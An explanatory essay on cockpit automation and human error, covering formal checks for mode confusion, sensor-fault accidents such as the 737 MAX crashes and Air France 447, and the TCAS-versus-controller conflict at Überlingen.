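The number of states multiplies with every setting an engineer adds. Thirty independent on-off settings have more than a billion combinations, and a numerical quantity such as altitude can take thousands of values. Rushby's models had at most 14 states, but similar programs routinely searched tens of millions at the time. *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, by Lüttgen and Carreno, compared several search tools on a flight guidance system larger than the MD-88 example, as part of a NASA programme.

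Simplifying the model reduces the number of states to check. Rushby's model doesn't represent altitude in feet, only the events of getting close to the target altitude and reaching it. It also allows impossible sequences, such as reaching the altitude before getting close to it. These can produce false alarms, but they cannot make the check miss a disagreement of the kind Rushby was looking for, because the simplified model still includes everything the modelled system can do.

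The search can detect only problems that the model includes. Comparing modes would not have revealed the misplaced track at Cairns, where the navigation mode worked as the crew expected but the computer gave it a wrong path.

Timing is a more serious gap. Rushby modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief about whether the altitude was armed flip at any moment, then added a light that showed whether it was. If the pilot looked at the light before each action, the action never had an unexpected result. But the model treats looking and acting as a single step, so the mode cannot change between them. According to *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a slide summary of the overshoot, the pilot had checked the annunciator and was reaching for the wheel when the autopilot entered capture mode. A light would not have helped at that moment, but keeping the altitude armed would have.

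Rushby acknowledges that the method also leaves out attention and the difficulty of recalling the right mental model. It can find a state in which a pilot would be wrong about the automation, but it can't estimate how often a busy crew would reach that state.

### Systems that learn

A neural network that chooses an aircraft's actions calculates each one from sensor readings that can take a vast number of values, so it has no short table of modes to search. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes ways to check whether such a network could choose an unsafe action in a given situation. In the worst case, the computation needed for an exact check grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output, but it may also include outputs the network would never produce.

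These checks cover one decision at a time and not what happens afterwards. The MD-88 overshoot took a sequence of three events, none dangerous alone, so they could miss a similar problem in a learned system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) suggests doing some verification while the system is running if engineers have no adequate model beforehand. That may catch a fault in operation, but too late to guide the design of the display or the training.

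Two projects from 2025 apply formal checks to people working with adaptive automation. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) used a program to learn a state machine from a simulated driver following another car. The program switched the gap between the cars among four levels and recorded how the driver accelerated or braked. The learned machine had 13 states and 52 transitions.

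Hajnorouzi and colleagues then treated driving as a game in which the automation must prevent a collision whatever the modelled driver and surroundings do. In the winning strategy, the automation leaves the driver alone when the gap is safe, gives a hint when risk rises, and brakes when the risk becomes critical. The learned machine only approximates the simulated driver, and the researchers added its timing by hand. They have not yet tested the strategy with real people. They did not check whether a driver would know which of the three modes the automation was in, so a controller that passes their test could still cause mode confusion.

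*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built for pilots of small urban aircraft. The assistant compares positions from satellite navigation, a laser scanner and motion sensors, and warns the pilot when the sensor in use seems unreliable. It learns from the pilot's replies which medium-sized errors deserve an alert. A coloured bar shows what it has learned, with red for error levels that will trigger an alert and green for those that will not.

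The researchers specified what each part of the system, including the pilot, must do, and used software to check whether the whole system then met its requirements. When they dropped the assumption that the pilot always answers an alert, the software found a failure in two steps. The system kept using an unreliable sensor although a reliable one was available. This result is useful for understanding how the pilot and assistant interact, but the model omits the assistant's learning, so the check cannot show whether the assistant might learn to suppress an alert that the pilot still expects.

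## Sensor faults: automation that acts on false data or hands back control

An automated system can work as designed and still endanger an aircraft if one of its measurements is wrong. If the system does not detect the fault, it acts on the false value and behaves in ways that make no sense to the crew. If it does detect the fault, it may switch itself off and return control to pilots who have the same bad instruments and do not yet know what went wrong.

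### Amsterdam, 2009

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. When the aircraft was at about 1,950 feet, the left one showed minus 8 feet.

The autothrottle took its height reading from the faulty left altimeter, so it switched to the mode that closes the thrust levers for touchdown. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, and kept following the radio beam towards the runway. As the speed fell, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the beam.

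The annunciator showed RETARD, the code for the touchdown mode, and the captain's screen showed the false height. But the crew had joined the beam from above and needed idle thrust to descend and slow down, so the closed thrust levers looked normal at first. Asiana's crew was in much the same position at San Francisco four years later. The stall warning came at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the levers forward, but the autothrottle was still on and closed them again, and full thrust came too late.

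### How one sensor could push down the nose of a 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that they would affect the aircraft's handling near a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the KNKT, explains in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that MCAS also made the MAX feel so similar to the previous model that pilots would not need simulator training to switch.

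MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. It activated when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, passed a threshold. A vane on each side of the nose measured this angle. MCAS alternated between two computers from one flight to the next, and each computer used only the vane on its own side.

Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had raised this limit from 0.6 degrees in the original design after flight tests at low speed. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two full activations without correction could take it to the end of its travel. Pilots could stop MCAS with the electric stabiliser trim switches on the control wheel, but it would activate again five seconds after they released the switches if the measured angle of attack was still too high.

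On earlier 737s, a pilot could also stop nose-down trim by pulling back on the control column. Boeing disabled this cutout while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling. As Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, pulling back would stop a faulty autopilot from trimming nose-down but would not stop MCAS, so a pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabiliser could not predict whether pulling would work. They classify this as a mode error and show that drawing the trim system as a state machine reveals it. They drew their diagram after the accidents, so it shows that the flaw could be found, but not that Boeing would have found it this way.

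### Lion Air 610

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Engineers had replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack vane the day before, and the replacement read 21 degrees too high. The KNKT concluded that a repair company had most likely miscalibrated it. A proper installation test should have caught the error, but the engineer had not recorded the test values, and the photographs offered as proof of the test showed a different aircraft.

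The flight recorder logged the 21-degree difference between the angle-of-attack vanes during the take-off run, but the cockpit displays did not show it. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and ran for most of the flight. The displays then showed messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, because the computers use the angle of attack to calculate both.

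An AOA DISAGREE message would have pointed to the vanes. Boeing had intended the message to be standard on every MAX, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20 percent of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. Lion Air had not bought the gauge. Its pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS either. Boeing had proposed leaving MCAS out, arguing that it worked in the background and needed no new procedure, and the FAA had agreed.

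The crew knew their instruments disagreed but could not tell which were wrong. The first officer asked a controller for their altitude, but the controller's screen showed the altitude the aircraft itself was transmitting. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer took more than a minute to find. The checklist required the crew to stabilise the aircraft and compare their speeds with a table, treating airspeed as unreliable if the difference was more than 20 knots. The two displays differed by only about 15 knots, and the aircraft soon became impossible to stabilise.

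MCAS first activated about two minutes after take-off, when the flaps were fully up. The captain ordered the flaps extended again, which disabled MCAS. The crew later retracted them with no recorded discussion, and the activations resumed. For more than five minutes, the captain countered each activation with the trim switches. Barshi and colleagues count 21 activations before the captain asked the first officer to take over. The captain had never mentioned the constant trimming and may not have been fully aware of doing it.

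The KNKT's timeline shows what happened in the minute after the handover. Before that, the captain had kept control by holding the stabiliser above about 5 on a scale where lower numbers are more nose-down and zero is the limit.

| Local time | Automatic nose-down trim (seconds) | Lowest stabiliser setting | First officer's nose-up trim (seconds) | First officer's pull on the column (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
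| 06:31:00 | 8 | 3.4 | 1 | not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 | 2.9 | 5 | 65 |
| 06:31:27 | 8 | 1.3 | 2 | 82 |
| 06:31:43 | 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 93 |

The first officer relied mainly on pulling, and the pull eventually reached 103 pounds. The recording ended at 06:31:54.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening and landed safely. The system activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they turned off the stabiliser's electric motor with the cutout switches beside the thrust levers. The captain of that flight knew that engineers had just replaced the vane, and an off-duty crew member helped in the cockpit. But the crew did not write in the aircraft's log that the stick shaker had run or that they had used the cutout switches, so neither the engineers in Jakarta nor the next crew could learn this from the log.

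### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In its safety analysis, Boeing considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, then trim the aircraft back to normal or use the procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

The Lion Air captain pulled on the column less than two seconds after the first activation. He did not use the trim switches until about ten seconds after that activation, and eight seconds after the second. The KNKT therefore found that the assumption was wrong mainly about what pilots would do. The pilots reacted quickly to the force they felt on the column, but the previous evening's crew took minutes to recognise its cause, and the accident crew never did.

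A runaway stabiliser normally moves continuously, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for a few seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and started again after a pause. The noise of the stick shaker could also have covered the sound of the trim wheel, which spins beside the pilots' knees whenever the stabiliser moves.

Boeing had tested unwanted activations in a simulator, but only up to the 0.6-degree limit that applied at high speed. It had not simulated a false angle-of-attack reading, which would also have set off the stick shaker and the disagreement messages. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to counter each one with trim.

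These judgments led Boeing to classify the hazard in normal flight as "major", a category that permits up to one failure in 100,000 flight hours. The next more severe category, "hazardous", permits one in 10 million. Boeing's records showed that the stick shaker had activated during or soon after take-off 25 times on 737s over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack readings. That is about once in 10 million hours, well within the limit for a major hazard but right at the limit for a hazardous one. The KNKT estimated a higher rate for the MAX, one failure per million hours of sensor use, but based this on a single event. At either rate, whether one vane was enough depended on the hazard's classification, which in turn depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond.

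The NTSB examined this reasoning across both MAX accidents in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the certification assumptions and the experience of crews who faced several alarms at once. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, one of the NTSB's seven recommendations was that safety assessments should consider how all the alerts a failure could produce would affect pilots' recognition and response. A designer who tests each alert separately may find that pilots understand all of them, but still may not know how pilots would respond to several at once. The NTSB report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it does not settle how well either crew performed.

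### Ethiopian 302 and the dispute over its crew

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had already told airlines about false MCAS activations and the cutout switches. Shortly after take-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right vane's never went above 15.3. The stick shaker started on the captain's side.

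The false angle affected the autopilot as well as MCAS. In comments published with *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the French investigation bureau, the BEA, says the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot and succeeded at about 1,000 feet. The crew had selected 238 knots, but the bad reading had pushed the autopilot's calculated minimum speed above the aircraft's maximum of 340 knots, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. It disconnected after 33 seconds. The autothrottle also failed to reduce power from take-off thrust.

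When the flaps were up, MCAS activated for nine seconds. The captain pulled on the column with at least 100 pounds of force but used the trim switches for only two seconds. The captain trimmed for longer after the second activation, and the crew then set the cutout switches. This stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was still far nose-down at 2.3 units. The captain was pulling with 80 pounds of force, and the speed was 332 knots and rising. As the speed rose, the air pressed harder on the tail, and the forces on the column and the hand-operated trim wheel became unmanageable.

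Less than three minutes later, the stabiliser moved electrically again, so the crew must have turned the motor back on. MCAS activated for about five seconds, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The crew had used the switches, which the Lion Air crew never did, but by then the aircraft was too fast and too far out of trim for that to be enough.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) published its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* in December 2022. The report attributes the crash to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false angle of attack, according to the probable cause quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB and the BEA published their own comments separately, which Flightradar24 called highly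 unusual. The NTSB (2022) said it did so because the EAIB had left the NTSB's comments out of the report, and the NTSB (2023) added that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance.

The BEA agreed with the EAIB about MCAS but wanted more contributing factors listed. The crew had not followed the procedures for a stall warning or unreliable airspeed before MCAS activated. The captain had kept trying to engage the autopilot, had trimmed too little, and had not reduced thrust when the speed became excessive. The airline had sent pilots information about MCAS through an electronic document system that could not show whether they had read or understood it. The BEA also thought events had overwhelmed the first officer, who had about 300 hours of flying experience.

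The criticism about thrust is persuasive, because lower speed would have reduced the forces the crew could not overcome, and a probable cause limited to MCAS does not explain why nobody closed the thrust levers. It is less fair to expect the crew to have followed both the stall and airspeed procedures. A pilot following the stall procedure treats the warning as real and lowers the nose, while a pilot following the airspeed procedure treats the instruments as suspect and sets the nose 10 degrees up and power at 80 percent. The crew had to choose between them a few hundred feet above the ground. Because neither pilot mentioned the disagreement messages, the BEA also infers that the crew never saw them, which is reasonable but not certain.

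The agencies also disagree about why the vane failed. The EAIB blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the BEA and the NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck and broken it.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The A330 gets its speed readings from three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes and the speed on the left pilot's display fell from about 275 knots to 60, but the automation did not act on this false data.

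The computers detected that the speeds did not match and stopped using them. At 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also changed from normal law to alternate law. A control law is the set of rules that computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Unlike normal law, alternate law allows a pilot to stall the aircraft. It also makes the aircraft more sensitive in roll.

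The flight path was normal at this point. The nose was about 2.5 degrees up and the engines were at cruise power, and holding both roughly constant would have kept the aircraft flying safely. The left display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

In that minute the copilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees and climbed. Within 11 seconds the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds", then noted the change to alternate law. But according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew did not carry out the checklist for unreliable speed. The screen that lists faults showed the loss of automatic thrust and the change of law, which were consequences of the speed disagreement. French investigators listed the failure to display that disagreement clearly as one of the factors.

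The stall warning had already sounded briefly twice. At 2:10:51 it began to sound continuously, and the aircraft really was about to stall. The pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. In alternate law the computers still trimmed the stabiliser to match the pilot's inputs, and over about a minute they moved it from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and started to fall.

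The stall warning then became misleading. The computers treat the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots, because the vanes that measure it need enough airflow to align themselves. After 54 seconds of continuous warning, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute at an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees, so little air entered the speed probes. The measured speeds became invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was more deeply stalled than before.

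Shortly afterwards, the pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid, and the warning sounded again. To a pilot judging by the warning alone, pushing forward would seem to cause a stall and pulling back would seem to end it.

The flight director could also have misled the pilot. Its guidance bars disappeared when the speeds became unreliable, but the crew left it on, and the bars returned whenever the computers had enough consistent data, sometimes with nose-up commands. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) notes that the flight recorder could not record the flight director, so investigators had to reconstruct its behaviour. They could establish roughly what the bars showed, but not whether the pilot was following them.

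It is also uncertain how the pilots interpreted the stall warning. They never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests they may have thought the warning was false or mistaken the shaking of the airframe for a sign of flying too fast. Distrusting the warning would be understandable, since they had just watched their speed readings fail. The investigators, quoted in Ranaudo's *Startled* (2019), thought the crew likely never understood that they had faced a "simple" loss of three airspeed sources. One copilot had named that loss almost at once, but the crew seem to have missed how little it required them to do.

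### When the autopilot hides the problem

The A330 was flying normally when its autopilot handed control back to the pilots. An autopilot can also compensate for a growing problem until it reaches its limit, then hand back control when the aircraft is already nearly out of control.

Comair Flight 3272, an Embraer 120 turboprop, crashed near Monroe, Michigan, on 9 January 1997, killing all 29 people on board. A thin, rough layer of ice had formed on its wings during the descent towards Detroit. As the aircraft slowed and turned left, the ice reduced the lift on the left wing more than on the right. The autopilot turned the control wheels to the right to counter this, but the left bank kept steepening. At about 45 degrees of bank the autopilot disconnected, as designed, and within seconds the aircraft had rolled almost upside down.

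The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the increasing force needed to hold the turn, and would have sped up or taken other action before losing control. With the autopilot on, the pilots could still see the wheel moving but could not feel that force. An autopilot that disconnects only at its limit hands back control when the problem is greatest and the crew has the least time to respond. An earlier alert that the autopilot was holding an unusual amount of control input could have warned the pilots while they still had time to act.

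### Telling a bad sensor from a bad flight condition

In each sensor accident, the cockpit contained some evidence that an indication was wrong, but the crew had to notice that evidence and know what it implied.

| Situation | Misleading indication | Evidence against it | What the crew lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish 1951 | Aircraft is at ground level | Right radio altimeter and ordinary altimeters | An alert that the radio altimeters disagreed |
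| Lion Air 610 | Aircraft is about to stall | Nearly level nose, high speed on both displays, and only one stick shaker active | The AOA DISAGREE message |
| Air France 447, first minute | Speed has collapsed | Nose angle and thrust had not changed when the speed fell | A message naming the speed disagreement |
| Air France 447, after the stall | Stall warning has stopped | Rapid fall with the nose above the horizon | A display of the angle of attack |

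Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. A crew can find out by checking a third source that does not depend on either sensor. For airspeed, the best source is usually the combination of nose angle and engine power, since a given combination produces a predictable speed. Checklists for unreliable airspeed rely on this, but a crew can use one only if they first suspect the instruments and the aircraft is steady enough to compare with the checklist's table.

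An angle-of-attack gauge would have been most useful on Air France 447, where the vanes were working and the measured angle passed 40 degrees. AVweb notes that the A330 did not display this angle directly to its pilots. On Lion Air 610, the captain's gauge would have shown the false reading and appeared to confirm the stall warning. The gauge would have helped only if the pilots had compared it with the first officer's, or if installing it had also activated the missing AOA DISAGREE message.

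### What changed afterwards

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months, and US certification law changed. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it activates only if both vanes agree, does so only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can overcome with the control column. Boeing also updated the manuals and pilot training, and made the AOA DISAGREE message work on aircraft without the optional gauge. When the vanes disagree, the pilots still have to deal with a stick shaker and conflicting speeds, but MCAS no longer moves the stabiliser at the same time.

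Airbus and Air France already knew that the A330's speed probes had problems. AVweb reports that work to replace them began two days before the accident, and that the European regulator had earlier decided not to make the change mandatory. The regulator required it after the accident. French investigators made 41 recommendations, which *Flying* says included better training, clearer instrument alerts and a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds. The investigators also asked regulators to reconsider when the flight director's bars should reappear automatically.

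All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous seven months, but none had practised it by hand at high altitude. The training recommendation addressed this gap. Pilots also learn little about diagnosing a failure when they know in advance which one will occur and when.

Ranaudo describes a study at Delft University of Technology that tested less predictable training on 20 experienced airline pilots. Ten practised a set of failures one at a time and knew in advance what each would be. The other ten practised the same failures in mixed order and knew only that something would go wrong. All 20 then flew a new scenario in which engine problems and a weakened rudder made a normal landing impossible. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed safely, compared with two of the other ten.

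The two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they reported the failures. The unpredictable training seems to have helped pilots work out what a failure meant and adapt to it, and those pilots rated the events as easier to understand. The groups were small, and pilots in a simulator knew they were in no danger, so the result may not carry over fully to a real emergency. But it is consistent with Air France 447, where a copilot identified the loss of airspeed within seconds and the crew still lost control.

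## Conflicting instructions from a collision-avoidance system and a controller

A crew can also receive two clear instructions that contradict each other. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by assigning headings and altitudes. If that fails, a separate onboard system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), tells the pilots to climb or descend. TCAS takes no account of the controller's instructions, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, and the controller may not know that TCAS has issued one.

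### How TCAS works

TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radio devices that also answer air traffic control radar. It gets the other aircraft's altitude from the reply, calculates its distance from the delay before the reply, and measures its bearing with a directional antenna. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is not working. In 2006, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Brazil after one crew failed to notice that their transponder had stopped working, and 154 people died.

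TCAS decides when to alert the crew by estimating the time left, because a fast aircraft is dangerous at a greater distance than a slow one. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation, traces this idea to a 1956 paper by the American scientist John Morrel. The basic calculation is:

*time to closest approach* = *distance* / *closing speed*

Two aircraft 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots would meet in about 36 seconds (7.11 / 710 = 0.010 hours). Above 20,000 feet, if two aircraft are likely to pass too close, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before they would meet. The spoken alert "traffic, traffic" prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to the pilots such as "climb, climb". The vertical speed indicator shows the required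 rate in green and the rates to avoid in red. A standard climb or descend advisory requires 1,500 feet per minute, and TCAS calculates the advisory on the assumption that the pilot will start to respond within five seconds.

If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages and choose opposite directions. A pilot who does the opposite of an advisory may therefore be moving the same way as the other aircraft.

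### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen, Germany. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both Boeing pilots died. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the collision in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

The two aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and a single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. A second controller had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The controller on duty was also guiding a delayed Airbus, using a different screen and radio frequency. Technicians had switched off the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but could not get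 through.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
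| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction only briefly. A copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot mentioned the climb instruction again after the last advisory, but nobody pursued the point.

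The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below. TCAS would very probably have prevented it too if both crews had followed its instructions. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

### What each party knew

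The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned to the Airbus. The radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and at 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing only 100 feet below its assigned altitude, which was within tolerance. The controller did not hear the Boeing's radio report, which overlapped with a call from the Airbus.

The Tupolev's crew had been following the Boeing on their TCAS display for over a minute and had seen its lights. They did not know that the Boeing's crew had an advisory to descend, and none of them reacted when the Boeing's crew reported it by radio. The controller had also told them that the traffic was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left. The BFU believed the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

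The Boeing's captain was briefly alone at the controls and followed the advisory correctly. The captain could have heard the controller's first instruction to the Tupolev, but the advisory sounded during the last second of that instruction. The BFU thought the captain probably did not work out what the instruction implied.

### Which instruction to obey

The Tupolev's operations manual ranked air traffic control instructions among the most important means of avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an additional instrument. It also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. A crew who had already begun to descend on a controller's orders could not comply with both parts if TCAS then advised a climb.

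International guidance was no clearer. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". Another warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but the warning was in an annex of mostly technical specifications. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. A pilot could take that to mean TCAS mattered only if the controller was unavailable, although the guide also told pilots not to delay or modify their response to an advisory.

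European regulators had published a leaflet in which they told pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instruction, but the leaflet had no legal force for either airline. The Tupolev's crew had studied TCAS in class and in a parked aircraft, but had never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's crew had practised with it in a simulator, though not with a controller contradicting the advisory.

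### The earlier warning from Japan

Almost the same thing had happened 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided near Yaizu. According to the ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), a controller told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend just as its TCAS issued a climb advisory. The other aircraft, a DC-10, received a TCAS advisory to descend, and both aircraft descended.

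The 747's pilot could see the DC-10 and judged that descending would resolve the conflict. The investigators considered it practically impossible to judge this at high speed and altitude until the aircraft are very close. Last-second manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 people on the 747. The Bulletin estimates the vertical separation at 130 feet, while Fullbrook (2002) reported that the aircraft came within about 33 feet of each other. If the pilot had followed the TCAS instruction, the 747 would have been at about 37,800 feet at the closest approach, well above the descending DC-10.

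The Japanese investigators asked for international rules that gave TCAS priority, but their report came out in July 2002, the month of the Überlingen collision.

### What changed

ICAO amended its rules after the two accidents (in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*). Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft.

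The software also changed. The version involved at Yaizu could not reverse its advisories in that situation. The version at Überlingen could, but only under strict conditions meant to prevent repeated reversals. One was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, so the software did not reverse its advisories. A reversal would have directed the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to continue descending. Version 7.1, mandatory for larger aircraft in Europe since December 2015, can reverse an advisory in cases like Yaizu.

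A third proposal was to show advisories on controllers' screens. The BFU recommended developing such a display because radio reports can arrive late or go unheard. The Boeing's report came 23 seconds after its advisory. By then, the controller had repeated the instruction to descend.

It is less clear how much a display would have helped that night. If advisories had arrived with the radar picture, the first could have appeared at about 21:35:00, three seconds before the controller repeated the instruction. The BFU also doubted that a controller who realised both aircraft were descending could have found a safe new instruction in the time left.

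One general argument against the display is that an advisory does not show what the aircraft will do, because many crews do not follow it promptly. Another is that the display could blur responsibility. A controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft once it leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory, but the screen might show the advisory before the pilot has maneuvered or reported anything. These are good reasons not to let controllers direct the escape, but weaker objections to a display meant only to stop them from issuing a contrary instruction.

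### How often pilots comply

Pilots still often fail to fly advisories correctly. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports on a EUROCONTROL study of radar data covering nine million flight hours. Pilots followed 38 percent of advisories, and in 58 percent of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. The controllers' federation IFATCA puts the share that went the opposite way at 34 percent.

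The result depends partly on when the researchers checked. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, although pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Some pilots who appeared to disobey may therefore have been slow to respond, for example because they were already climbing when told to descend. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* did not examine the reasons. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL acknowledged that the study could not directly establish whether poor compliance had reduced safety, though the study found cases where incorrect responses left much less vertical separation.

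Other compliance figures are higher. According to The Air Current, the FAA has put compliance at 65 percent for climb advisories and 70 percent for descend advisories, with much lower rates near the ground. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration but complied fully in only 68 percent of runs. Training was effective. Changes to the traffic display made no significant difference, so a lack of visible traffic information may not be why pilots disobey.

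All of these studies measured whether pilots obeyed. None tested whether a pilot could recognise a wrong advisory.

### ACAS X and the optimised table

Needless alerts are one possible reason for poor compliance, since they can erode pilots' trust. TCAS projects current flight paths forward and applies fixed thresholds. Suppose an aircraft is climbing fast towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft, and its autopilot is about to level it off safely. The projection does not include the planned level-off, so TCAS may issue an advisory.

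ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces much of this logic with a table that engineers compute in advance. They start with a probabilistic model of how the two aircraft move, including the chance that either one will level off or change its rate of climb. They then assign a very large penalty to a near collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Katz (2025) reviews both ACAS X and TCAS among the approaches that regulators have accepted.

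A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each combination of height difference, vertical speeds, time left and current advisory, it calculates the expected cost of every available action, including waiting. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation, allowing for errors in its measurements, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

*expected cost* = (*probability of near collision* × *cost of near collision*) + *expected cost of advisories*

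Suppose, for illustration, that the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a near collision and 10 points to an advisory. If waiting carries a 0.05 percent chance of a near collision and climbing now reduces it to 0.01 percent, the expected penalty is 5 points for waiting and 11 for climbing, so the system issues no advisory. If the chances are 2 percent and 0.2 percent, the expected penalty is 200 points for waiting and 30 for climbing, so it tells the crew to climb. This example ignores the penalties for advisories that might be needed later, which the real table includes.

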